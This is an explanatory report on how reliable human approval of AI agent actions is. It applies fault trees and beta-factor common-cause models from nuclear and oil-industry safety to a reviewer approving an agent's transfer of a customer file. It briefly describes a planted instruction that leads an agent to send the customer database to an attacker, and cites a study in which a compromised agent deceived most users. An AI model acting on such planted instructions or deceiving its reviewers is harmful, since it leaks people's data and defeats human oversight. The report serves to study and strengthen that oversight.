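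Deliberate deception is more likely than tiredness to defeat all three checks on the same request. Because a refusal on any ground stops the transfer, a deceiver has a reason to make the request look safe, lawful and correct. Deception is also harder to notice than most reviewers expect. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent deceived them.

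### When only one check fails

An employee who has never read the company's data-protection rules may have a legal miss rate close to 1 while their other two miss rates are low. Replacing them with a better-rested employee who knows the rules no better would not improve the legal check.

The same people can also perform very differently from one request to the next. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry had to allow or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants approved 40% of these, but the rate varied from 21% for a public post about the user's travels to 88% for a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some approvals may reflect preference rather than error, since a call to the airport does little harm. Even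 so, the 40% average is a poor estimate of the approval rate for either action.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

A reviewer may also fail to make a check because nobody asked for it. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people, most of them software engineers, reviewed a 160-line change to a program. The researchers had planted two security flaws in the change. The program wrote a user's password and email address to an error log, and it scrambled passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

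Of the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions, one found the logging flaw (3%) and seven found the MD5 flaw (21%). Of the 41 told to focus on security, 19 found the logging flaw (46%) and 25 found the MD5 flaw (61%). Two more groups received the same instruction and a checklist, one group a general list of 22 items and the other a list of 7 items tailored to the code. Neither checklist made a significant difference.

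The paper reports that the instruction made reviewers "eight times more likely" to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rate, averaged over both flaws and all three instructed groups, rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about 4.5.

Many of the uninstructed reviewers said they had been concentrating on other qualities of the code, and others lacked the knowledge. One said they "would assume there would be some separate security assessment". If nobody has told the employee with the customer file that the click is supposed to stop attacks, they may also assume that the security team has already checked.

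Other experiments also show that naming the duty helps. Braz and colleagues describe a study in which 40 computer science students wrote code to store passwords. Twelve of the 20 students to whom security was mentioned stored the passwords securely, compared with none of the other 20. In an earlier code-review experiment by Braz's group, many developers who had missed a common flaw found it once the researchers told them it was there. That experiment had no comparison group, so a second look at the code may have helped too.

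None of this shows that a security duty makes people worse at their other duties. Braz and colleagues planted only security flaws, so they couldn't measure whether the instructed reviewers missed ordinary bugs more often.

In their results, 43 of the 150 reviewers found both flaws, 49 found only one and 58 found neither. If the misses had been independent within each of the four groups, about 49 reviewers would have found neither. The two misses were therefore partly linked, even after allowing for the instructions, but about a third of the reviewers caught one flaw and missed the other.

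### Looking for two things at once

Vision researchers have tested more directly whether a second target makes people worse at finding the first. Menneer and colleagues used X-ray images to compare a single search for two categories of object with a separate search for each, as *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes. *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search* summarises this research as showing that people are often slower and less accurate when they look for two targets at once than when they search for each separately. Psychologists call this difference the dual-target cost. Mestry and colleagues found a similar limit when people searched for two faces instead of one.

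Looking for two targets at once is harder when they are far apart on some feature, such as colour, and many other objects in the picture fall between them on that feature. For example, someone looking for red and yellow objects would have a hard time if most of the other objects were orange.

People may perform worse when searching for two targets at once because they can't guide their eyes towards both kinds of object. *Concurrent evaluation of independently cued features during perceptual decisions and saccadic targeting* raises another possibility, that people can pick out candidates for both targets but struggle to apply two sets of criteria when deciding whether a candidate matches. An employee has no trouble finding the approval message but must judge it by three sets of criteria. The drop in performance is therefore more likely to carry over to approvals if it comes from deciding whether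 a candidate matches than if it comes from guiding the eyes.

### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in many other tasks, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it affects trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of real targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%.

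People may miss rare targets because of a criterion shift, in which those who seldom see a target demand stronger evidence before they report one. They may also miss them through inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering caused most of the misses. Mind wandering would affect all three checks on the customer file.

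Rarity can also weaken one check more than the others. Suppose the agent often attaches the wrong file but almost never acts on an attacker's instruction. The frequent mistakes may not keep the employee alert to attacks. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that people missed the rarer targets more often even when common ones were present, by about 8 percentage points in one experiment and 12 in another. These gaps were at least as large as those from making all targets rare. An employee could therefore have a good record of catching wrong files and still be likely to miss an attack.

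The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including pairs of searchers, enforced slower responses and extra common targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also produced more false alarms, which at an approval step would mean blocking requests that should be approved. More recent experiments have reduced the effect with rewards and with false feedback.

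### From pictures to approval prompts

Visual search differs from approving a request, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages. In a search experiment, the target is somewhere in the picture and a careful look will find it, but the evidence against a customer-file request may be in a contract or an email that the employee never opens. A searcher makes hundreds of quick judgments about shapes and colours, while the employee has to interpret a sentence and may need to know the law. A company therefore shouldn't add 8 or 12 points to a miss rate to account for an attack being rare.

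The direction of the rarity effect is more likely to transfer to approvals, since it appears in both experts and volunteers, and in both mammography and driving. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare cases in which oversight matters most. The dual-target cost is less useful for predicting how approvals will go, because its size changes with the targets even within visual search, and the studies of people supervising agents did not vary how many duties a reviewer had. An employee with three duties may do each one worse than a specialist would, but these studies did not measure how much worse.

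Half of the requests in the AI agent experiment by Hossain and colleagues were bad, and so were seven of the eighteen actions in Yan's. Few employees see bad requests that often, and this rarity could make the miss rate at a real approval step higher than the 55% or 40% in those studies. But the participants had no real money or data at stake, and an employee who did might read more carefully.

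## How much risk does sharing one approval add?

If a company counts three checks that share one approver as three barriers against the same harm, it can underestimate the risk a hundredfold. If the checks guard against three different harms, sharing the approver doesn't change the average number of failures, but the failures tend to happen together. The miss rates, frequencies and costs in the approval examples below are illustrative. Most examples use a miss rate of 0.1 to keep the arithmetic easy, though the volunteers who tested approval screens for Hossain and colleagues missed far more than that.

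### How a fault tree works

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. A fault tree has an unwanted outcome, the top event, at the top and failures, the basic events, at the bottom. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. The event above an OR gate happens if any of the gate's inputs happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all of its inputs happen.

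*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) gives the example of two pumps that send water to a reactor through a single valve. Either pump is enough. The top event, no water reaching the reactor, happens if the valve fails closed or both pumps fail. If C is the valve failing closed and A and B are the pump failures, the tree becomes C + A·B, where "+" means OR and "·" means AND.

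A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. The water system has two minimal cut sets, failure of the valve and failure of both pumps. If each part fails independently with probability 0.1, the water stops with probability 0.1 + 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.109. We subtract 0.001 because the first two terms both count the case in which all three parts fail. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes one-event cut sets as often being a system's weak links, and gives a single human error as an example.

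Each tree covers only its own top event, so the customer file needs three:

- **Records reach an attacker** if a planted instruction prompts the transfer AND the employee approves it.
- **The company discloses records unlawfully** if the transfer breaks a law or a contract AND the employee approves it.
- **The wrong records go out, or go to the wrong recipient,** if the agent makes a mistake AND the employee approves the transfer.

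"The employee approves it" appears in every tree. The mail server's block on unknown addresses would go under the AND gate of the first tree, because an emailed attack must get past both the server and the employee. The shared folder would add an OR gate to all three trees, because the agent can upload a file there without approval. Anyone who draws the trees carefully will find that route before estimating any probabilities. The calculations below leave out the mail server and the folder so that the approval is the only control.

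### Why three entries for one click count once

Suppose the manager with the risk register wants to know how likely an attack is to succeed once it has produced a request. The manager puts the register's three entries for the approval click under an AND gate and multiplies their miss rates, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the attack seems to have a one in a thousand chance of succeeding.

But all three entries stand for the same event, A, in which the employee clicks approve on this request. In Boolean algebra, where events either happen or don't, repeating an event changes nothing (A·A = A, the idempotent law). So A·A·A is also A, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.1. Conditional probability gives the same answer. Once the employee has clicked approve, the other two entries each have probability 1, so the calculation should be 0.1 × 1 × 1.

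The lower the employee's miss rate, the more the false multiplication exaggerates the protection. With a miss rate of 0.4, the manager would claim 0.064, which is about six times too low. With a miss rate of 0.01, the manager would claim one in a million when the true rate is one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times too low.

If the employee makes three separate mental checks, some requests that pass the check for attacks may still fail the legal one. But when an attacker asks for a lawful transfer of the correct file, only the check for attacks can catch it, because the other two have a miss rate of 1.

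Some attacks involve an obvious legal problem or a wrong file, and the other checks may help catch those. But a miss rate measured at the approval click already includes that help. If an employee approves 10 of the 100 attacks in a seeded test, the 90 refusals include any made because the file looked wrong. Multiplying the 0.1 miss rate by two more miss rates would count those refusals twice.

Repeated events are harder to spot in a large tree. Vesely and colleagues start from a more complicated tree that reduces to the same two cut sets as the water system. In terms of the pumps and valve, it has two branches under an AND gate. One branch occurs if the valve or at least one pump fails, and the other occurs if the valve fails or both pumps fail. If each component has a failure probability of 0.1, the branches have probabilities of 0.271 and 0.109. Multiplying them gives about 0.03, but the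 correct answer is still 0.109, because the same valve and pumps appear in both branches.

*Cut Set Analysis*, a chapter about fault tree software, describes this problem in trees that a program calculates one gate at a time. The remedy is to reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets before putting in any numbers. A program can do this only if the repeated event has the same label everywhere. If three teams enter the same approval click under three names, the program will treat it as three events.

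### Safety studies that may have counted an operator twice

Professional safety studies appear to contain the same mistake. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, companies that stored petrol and similar liquids sent the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, estimates of how often their tanks might overflow. They used layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of an initial fault by the miss rate of each protection. This is valid only if the protections are independent of one another and of the initial fault.

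*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of these studies in detail. In one, a company received 14 shipments of ethanol a year. To estimate how often a ship would bring too much, the study multiplied 14 by three probabilities: 0.001 that a ship carried more than its documents showed, 0.001 that an outside inspector missed the excess, and 0.1 that a tank operator failed to notice during the transfer. The result is 0.0000014 a year, or about once in 700,000 years.

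The study then counted operators' monitoring of the tank's level gauge as another layer of protection, with a miss rate of 0.19. Chambers and colleagues thought this might count the same monitoring twice. If it did, removing the duplicate would raise the estimated frequency of an overflow from this cause tenfold.

Another pair of figures in the study had a similar fault. The study assumed a probability of 0.1 that anyone would be in the affected area and a further 0.1 that the accident would kill someone. It justified the second figure by the small number of people on site, which the first figure already accounted for.

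The company's study found that its existing protections met its risk target. Chambers and colleagues concluded that the study's frequencies for the initial faults were too low and called for a more detailed check. They knew the site only from the documents, so they couldn't establish how far the operators' tasks overlapped in practice.

Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, lists circumstances in which HSE would refuse to credit an operator as an independent layer, including when the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and display, or has other demands on their time. The customer-file employee learns about each transfer from the agent's own explanation and has other work to do, so by HSE's standard the approval might not count as even one independent layer.

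### Which shared causes belong in the tree

An analyst can include a shared cause in two ways, which Rausand calls explicit and implicit modelling. In explicit modelling, the analyst draws the shared cause as its own basic event. Rausand's examples include human errors, shared equipment, power failures and floods.

He illustrates the method with two sensors that should detect high pressure. Both may fail independently, so their two failures go under an AND gate. Solids may also plug the pipe connection that the sensors share, or someone may have miscalibrated both. Either cause alone defeats the pair, so each goes under an OR gate as a one-event cut set. The analyst can then see how much of the risk comes from the plugged connection and how much cleaning it would help.

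Analysts use implicit modelling for the remaining similarities if drawing each one separately would make the tree unmanageable. They combine these similarities into a single event and estimate its probability with a general model such as the beta factor.

The NRC's 1989 *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* draws the same boundary. For modelling purposes, it defines common-cause failures as dependent failures whose causes the analyst has not already included in the fault tree as basic events. NUREG/CR-5485, the later NRC guide with the relief-valve example, likewise has the analyst model known shared equipment explicitly and use a parametric factor only for the remaining dependent failures. The 1989 procedures also list cases where "the same equipment provides multiple functions" among the functional couplings, which analysts normally model explicitly.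 An employee whose click serves three safety functions fits that description.

Ignoring the rule gives wrong numbers even when the analyst tries to be careful. Suppose an analyst treats the three register entries as three similar components and assumes that 10% of their failures come from a shared cause. The calculated chance that all three miss the attack is 0.1 × 0.1 for the shared failures plus 0.09³ for the separate ones, or about 0.011. This is higher than the manager's 0.001 but still about nine times too low, because the analyst estimated the dependence between the entries when it was already known to be complete.

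The opposite mistake is to count the employee's lapse twice, by entering it as a shared event and then adding a beta factor for the same lapse.

### Three different harms

The calculation changes when the three checks protect against different things, so none backs up another. Suppose three harmful requests reach the employee in one afternoon: first an attack, then an unlawful transfer, then a wrong file. The employee has a 0.1 probability of missing each one.

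At one extreme, the misses are independent, so missing the attack makes the employee no more likely to miss the wrong file. At the other extreme, one cause decides the whole afternoon. On one such afternoon in ten the employee is exhausted and approves all three requests, and on the other nine they catch all three. These are the illustrative results:

| Harmful requests approved | Probability if independent | Probability if fully shared |
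| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Exactly one | 0.243 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 0.027 | 0 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| At least one | 0.271 | 0.1 |
| Average number approved | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average number of misses is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, however dependent the misses are on each other. Full sharing lowers the chance of at least one miss that afternoon, but makes missing all three a hundred times more likely. A real employee will usually fall between the two columns, because some causes, such as not knowing the law, disable only one check.

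Reliability engineers find the same pattern in equipment. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Reliability Analysis of Complex Systems under Earthquake Conditions* compares parallel systems, which work as long as one part works, with series systems, which need every part. When an earthquake affects the parts in similar ways, parallel systems become more likely to fail and series systems less likely.

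An older American method for estimating earthquake risk at reactors raised the chance of joint failures to account for shared causes, but didn't lower the chance of at least one failure. Many different combinations of failures can damage a reactor core, so the calculation needs both adjustments. Researchers who made both found that the older method could significantly overestimate the probability of core damage. An analyst of approvals would make a similar mistake by raising the chance that all three functions fail to 0.1 while leaving the chance of at least one failure at 0.271.

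If the degree of dependence is unknown, adding the probabilities is safer than multiplying them. Vesely and colleagues point out that the sum of the input probabilities never understates the probability of an OR gate's output. Here the sum is 0.3, slightly above the figure for independent misses and three times the figure for fully shared ones. Multiplying to find the chance that all three checks fail could give an answer a hundred times too low.

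### When clustering matters

Whether a company should worry about failures happening together depends on how the losses combine. Suppose one miss costs $10,000. The next table gives three illustrative ways further misses on the same afternoon might add to the total cost.

| How losses combine | Cost of one, two and three misses | Average cost if independent | Average cost if fully shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
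| They add | $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| They compound | $10,000, $40,000, $90,000 | $3,600 | $9,000 |
| The first miss does all the damage | $10,000, $10,000, $10,000 | $2,710 | $1,000 |

Losses add up when the harms don't make one another worse. If the employee approves three faulty mailings to three groups of customers, the company apologises and reprints three times. Over a hundred such afternoons, it would pay for about 30 reprints whether the mistakes came one at a time or three at a time.

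One failure can increase the loss from another. The employee might approve a transfer that puts the full customer database in a contractor's folder, and an hour later approve a request that gives an attacker access to that folder. Either mistake alone might have done limited damage, but together they expose every customer's data to the attacker. A regulator may also treat three failures in one afternoon more severely than three in separate years, and see them as evidence that the company had no working control.

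Sharing one approval can even reduce the average loss. Once a customer list is public, leaking it again does little further harm, so three leaks at once do less harm than three on separate days.

An average can hide the most important outcome. If a company could survive any two of these losses but not all three, full sharing would raise its chance of ruin on such an afternoon from 0.001 to 0.1. Managers would also have fewer chances to notice a weak control, because something would go wrong on only 10 of every 100 such afternoons, compared with about 27 if the misses were independent. All three harms would happen on each of those 10 afternoons.

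### When one attack causes all three harms

So far, each request has involved only one of the three harms, but a single request can involve all three. A planted instruction might tell the agent to attach the whole customer database and send it to the attacker's address under the contractor's name. That request is an attack, an unlawful disclosure and a transfer of the wrong file to the wrong recipient. The demands on the three safety functions are then correlated, meaning that when one arises, the others are more likely to arise.

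Earthquakes pose the same problem for reactors because one shock stresses many components at once. An NRC report on earthquake risk therefore calls for estimating the joint probability that two or more components fail in an earthquake of a given size, and comparing it with the probability if the failures were independent.

Suppose each of the three harms affects one request in a thousand. If they arise independently, one request in a billion involves all three. If half of all attacks involve all three, one request in 2,000 does. An employee with a miss rate of 0.1 would then approve a triple harm about once in 20,000 requests, compared with once in ten billion if the harms arose independently.

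Both cases average 3 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0003 harms per request, because each harm is still present in one request in a thousand. In practice, attacks would probably also raise the average by adding unlawful transfers and wrong files to the ordinary ones.

A request with three faults gives the employee three chances to notice something wrong. If each of the employee's three mental checks independently missed 10% of faults, only one such request in a thousand would get through. This is the only situation in which the manager's multiplication could be right. But the checks are unlikely to be independent, because they all rely on the same one-line explanation, which the attacker may have influenced.

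The attack can also change the miss rate. NASA notes that the probability of each event in a sequence depends on the events before it. The relevant miss rate is therefore the one for this kind of attack, which may be much higher than the employee's average on easier tests. If the employee misses 10% of the attacks in a seeded test but 40% of those where the attacker wrote the explanation, the triple harm would get through about once in 5,000 requests instead of once in 20,000.

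## What does the beta factor estimate, and how is it chosen?

The beta factor (β) is the fraction of a control's failures that come from a shared cause and disable its whole group. The main international standard gives sensors and valves a β of 1% to 10%. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) suggests 11% to 20%, based on a review of maintenance records from the Norwegian oil and gas industry. None of these figures come from people approving requests, so a company that applies the model to approval steps has to estimate its own β or try several values.

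### Splitting the miss rate

The beta-factor model splits the miss rate of one control, Q, into a shared part, βQ, and an independent part, (1 − β)Q. The shared part is the probability that a common cause makes every control in the group miss the request. The independent part is the probability that this control misses it from a cause that affects only that control.

Now suppose n similar controls check the same harmful request. They all miss it if the shared cause occurs, which has probability βQ. They also all miss it if each one fails separately, and the probability of that is (1 − β)Q multiplied by itself n times. Adding the two gives

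joint miss rate ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ.

The sum ignores a small overlap between the two routes, which hardly matters when miss rates are around 0.1. With Q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.01 and the independent part is 0.09:

| Number of controls | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
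| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

The second control cuts the joint miss rate by a factor of more than five, but the fourth cuts it by only about 6%. Adding controls can't bring the rate below βQ = 0.01, because it doesn't make the shared cause rarer. With three controls, halving β would lower the rate to about 0.006, a much larger reduction than a fourth control would give.

Dependence matters most when each control has a low miss rate. Two controls with miss rates of 0.01 and a β of 0.1 have a joint miss rate of about 0.0011, eleven times the rate for independent controls. If each control misses 40% of bad requests, as some reviewers in the experiments did, the same β raises the joint miss rate only from 0.16 to about 0.17. A company with reviewers like that would gain more by helping each reviewer catch more bad requests than by making the reviewers more independent.

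β covers only the misses that a shared cause produces, so it differs from the share of one control's misses that another control also makes. Two independent controls with miss rates of 0.4 will each share 40% of their misses with the other by chance, even though β is zero.

### One reviewer with three functions

The same formula can describe three safety functions performed by a single employee, but β then represents the share of the employee's misses that are total lapses, in which they would have approved anything.

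On the afternoon when an attack, an unlawful transfer and a wrong file each reach the employee, the employee has a 0.1 probability of missing each one. If half of those misses come from lapses that last the whole afternoon, β is 0.5. The probability of approving all three is then 0.05 + 0.05³, or about 0.05. This is half the probability if misses were fully shared and fifty times the probability if they were independent. The chance of at least one miss is about 0.19, and the average number of misses is still 0.3.

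The joint miss rate for separate controls is the chance that one harm gets past all of them, while for one employee performing three safety functions it is the chance that three different harms all get through. A β estimated for one case therefore doesn't apply to the other. For example, two employees may rarely miss the same attack, making β between them low, but each may occasionally spend an afternoon approving everything, making β across each employee's functions high.

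The formula also assumes that every function has the same miss rate. Suppose the employee knows little law and misses half of all unlawful transfers. A lapse rate of 0.05 would account for half of the attacks they miss but only a tenth of the unlawful transfers they miss, so no single β fits both. In that case it's simpler to estimate the lapse rate itself and enter it in the fault tree as a shared event.

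### Scoring a system with a checklist

Rausand lists three ways to determine β: expert judgment, checklists and observed data. Checklists also depend on judgment, since experts choose the questions and decide how much each answer counts.

The best-known checklist is in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has about 40 yes-or-no questions about topics such as physical separation, diversity of technology and staff, maintenance procedures, training, and control of temperature and humidity. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β. This β is between 0.5% and 5% for logic solvers (the devices that decide whether to trip a safety function), and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

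Hauge and colleagues criticise the checklist for responding too little to improvements. A company usually has to improve its answers to several questions before β changes, so separating two components better might make no difference. They also find some of the questions too general to answer while a plant is still being designed, and suggest that the 10% ceiling may be too low for some facilities.

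The British nuclear industry uses the unified partial method, which Brand proposed in 1996. It derives β from eight factors: redundancy and diversity, separation, understanding, analysis, operator interaction, safety culture, environmental control and environmental tests. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) describes it as the normal way to set β for Britain's gas-cooled reactors.

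Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, set out a scoring table of this kind for hardware, based on a method that Humphreys published in 1987 and Brand later modified. The analyst grades each factor from A (poor) to E (ideal), looks up the points for each grade, adds them and divides by 51,000. These are the totals for a system with the same grade on every factor:

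| Grade on all eight factors | Total points | β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 15,300 | 30% |
| B | 3,678 | 7.2% |
| C | 884 | 1.7% |
| E | 51 | 0.1% |

The interface between people and equipment has the largest weight. If a system rated C on every factor falls to an A on just this one, its points rise from 884 to 3,711 and its β from 1.7% to 7.3%. One serious weakness can therefore dominate the result, which seems right for shared failures.

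An older method instead gives each of 19 defences a score between zero and one, with low scores for strong defences, and multiplies the scores. Shorthill and colleagues point out that a system with eighteen nearly worthless defences, each scoring 0.99, and one good defence scoring 0.1 would get a β of only 0.083.

The evidence behind the additive method's scores is also thin. Rausand notes that common-cause failures are too rare to show with statistical significance how each factor affects β, and that nobody has shown that β is a simple weighted sum of the factors. The factors also influence one another.

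A company could use these checklists to look for weaknesses in an approval step, such as two reviewers reading the same summary, having the same training or reporting to the same manager. But the points and weights come from judgments about equipment, so a β of 2% for two reviewers would look more precise than it is. Shorthill and colleagues thought the hardware scores were unsuitable even for software, so they changed the weights and raised the upper limit from 30% to 99.9%, because redundant copies of the same program contain the same defects.

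### What Norwegian maintenance records showed

Hauge and colleagues, most at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas facilities. They met staff from each facility for three to five days and went through three or four years of records, asking what had failed and whether any failures shared a cause. They concentrated on dangerous failures that nobody would discover until a test or an emergency.

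| Equipment | Hidden failures | Of these, in shared-cause events | New β | β in 2013 handbook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters (level, pressure, temperature, flow) | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

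Every new value is at least twice the old one. For two shutdown valves that each fail once in a hundred demands, raising β from 5% to 12% would raise the chance that both fail from about 0.0006 to about 0.0013.

Hauge and colleagues explain that the old values were so low because they came mainly from expert judgment and figures from the nuclear industry, with little operating data from the petroleum industry. Facilities also paid little attention to shared causes in their daily work. They had never recorded many of the multiple failures in the review as common-cause failures, even when the same fault had turned up in test after test. On one air inlet, six fire dampers failed to close during a test. The same six failed again two years later, and nobody investigated further.

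Some of the causes were simple mistakes repeated across a group. Eleven valves failed to close because they were the type that opens when it loses power, installed where the type that closes was needed. Two dampers failed because someone had mounted their actuators wrongly, probably on the same occasion.

Part of the increase may come from how the researchers counted. They included valves that failed together even when the valves belonged to different safety functions, which tends to raise the estimate. They also had to choose among three formulas. For level transmitters, the records contained 54 hidden failures, 13 of them in three shared events that involved nine, two and two transmitters:

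- Dividing the 13 shared failures by all 54 gives a β of 24%.
- Treating each shared event as if it had disabled only two transmitters gives 6 ÷ 47, or 13%.
- Estimating the chance that one transmitter's failure also affects another given member of its group gives 18%, but only on the assumption that every group had nine members.

The researchers relied most on the last method and then adjusted the results by judgment. The method gave 37% for fire dampers, which they thought too high to apply generally, so they suggested 20%.

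β varied even more between facilities than between formulas. For shutdown valves, it ranged from 5% at one site to 40% at another. At one facility, every hidden fire damper failure was part of a shared event, while some facilities had no shared events for certain equipment. Hauge and colleagues therefore wrote new checklists for adjusting the average to a particular site. A missing defence triples the weight of the problem it should prevent, and a defence with a documented strong effect reduces that weight to a tenth. In their worked example for shutdown valves, the adjustments multiply the average of 12% by 0.79, giving 9.5%.

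They also found that changing the modelling technique usually altered the estimated unavailability of a safety system by a few per cent, and occasionally by 30% to 40%, while failure data for the same equipment often differed by more than a factor of ten. For approval steps, the guess at β is similarly likely to matter far more than the choice of formula.

### Where the model goes wrong

The beta-factor model allows only two kinds of failure, those that affect one control and those that affect the whole group. It cannot represent a case where a shared cause makes only two of three reviewers miss an attack. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, found 20 versions of the model dating from 1974 onwards. They report that the original works well for pairs but underestimates the reliability of larger groups.

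The model also assumes identical controls. Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of attacks and a program misses 5%. If the analyst sets β at 0.2 and applies it to the reviewer's miss rate, the shared part is 8% of attacks, which is impossible because the program misses only 5%. Applying the same β to the program's miss rate gives 1%. When the controls are unequal, it's safer to estimate the joint miss rate directly.

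In real systems, what two controls share also varies from pair to pair. *Extending the Alpha Factor Model*, by O'Connor and Mosleh, uses an example of three pumps with invented failure data. The first pump shares a room and a maintenance team with the second, but only an installation procedure with the third. In their calculation, about 3.9% of pump failures are shared between the first and second pumps, and about 0.1% between the first and third. A model that treats all pairs alike would not show this difference.

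One fix is to give each group of similar controls its own β. If three reviewers read the same summary and two of them also had the same training, an analyst could assign a β of 0.1 to the summary and 0.2 to the training. The two with the same training would then have 30% of their misses in common with other reviewers. Shorthill and colleagues use this method for software, and warn that the β values for one control can add up to more than 1 if the analyst isn't careful. Čepin (2026) extends the alpha-factor model, described below, so that it also allows a component to belong to several groups.

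Rausand criticises a side effect of lowering β. When analysts reduce β but leave Q unchanged, the independent part, (1 − β)Q, rises, as if removing a shared cause had created new independent failures. Suppose two reviewers each have a miss rate of 0.1, half of it shared, so the shared and independent parts are both 0.05. If giving them separate sources of information removes four fifths of the shared misses, the shared part falls to 0.01, the independent part stays at 0.05, and Q falls to 0.06.

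| | Shared part | Independent part | Miss rate of each reviewer | Joint miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0525 |
| After, with Q wrongly fixed at 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.0181 |
| After, with Q corrected | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.0125 |

An analyst who keeps Q at 0.1 underestimates the benefit to each reviewer and overestimates the joint miss rate by 45%. Rausand says analysts can easily correct for this but often forget. The C-factor model avoids the problem by defining the shared part as C times the independent part. In this example C falls from 1 to 0.2, and the total miss rate falls with it.

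### Counting pairs and triples

Two models handle partial failures. The multiple Greek letter model keeps β and adds more parameters, while the alpha-factor model starts from the number of controls that failed in each event.

Suppose three reviewers separately judge the same 100 bad requests. All three refuse 75 of them. Of the other 25, 21 are missed by only one reviewer, 3 by exactly two, and 1 by all three. The misses are evenly spread, so each reviewer misses ten requests: seven alone, two with one colleague, and one with both. For simplicity, assume that every miss by more than one reviewer has a shared cause.

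Three of each reviewer's ten misses are shared, so β is 0.3. The beta-factor model predicts that all three reviewers will miss a request with probability 0.03 + 0.07³, or about 0.03. The true probability is 0.01. The prediction is about three times too high because the model treats every miss shared by two reviewers as shared by all three.

The multiple Greek letter model keeps β = 0.3 and adds γ (gamma), the fraction of a reviewer's shared misses that involve both other reviewers. Here γ is one third, so the probability that a shared cause makes all three miss is β × γ × Q = 0.3 × ⅓ × 0.1 = 0.01. A fourth reviewer would require another parameter, δ (delta).

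The alpha-factor model looks at the 25 requests that at least one reviewer missed. Of these, 21 involved one reviewer, 3 involved two and 1 involved all three, so α₁ = 0.84, α₂ = 0.12 and α₃ = 0.04. The probability that all three miss together is

3α₃ ÷ (α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃) × Q = 0.12 ÷ 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The multiple Greek letter and alpha factor models contain the same information. Multiple Greek letter parameters are fractions of one reviewer's misses, while alpha factors are fractions of failure events, which analysts can count directly in an incident log. The formula above applies when every control gets the same test at the same time. Degonish notes in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* that the NRC's guide treats staggered tests separately.

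The assumption about overlaps is a strong one, because three independent reviewers who each miss 10% of requests would still produce, on average, 2.7 requests in a hundred that exactly two of them miss. In a real test of this size, the three double misses could easily be due to chance, and a company would need many more seeded requests to estimate α₂ with any confidence.

### What changed in 2026

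American nuclear analysts mostly use alpha factors, with values from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. In a 2026 conference paper, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues described two ways to make these values more specific.

One of them separates alpha factors by cause: component, design, environment, human and other. The starting estimates for environmental causes are two to three times the general ones, while those for human causes are up to 25% lower. But the pattern differs between machines. When motor-driven pumps in groups of two fail to start, about 1.1% of all failure events disable both pumps, compared with 1.9% of failure events due to human error. Human error here means things like poor maintenance or departing from a procedure, so the figures are weak evidence of how often two reviewers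 approve the same bad request.

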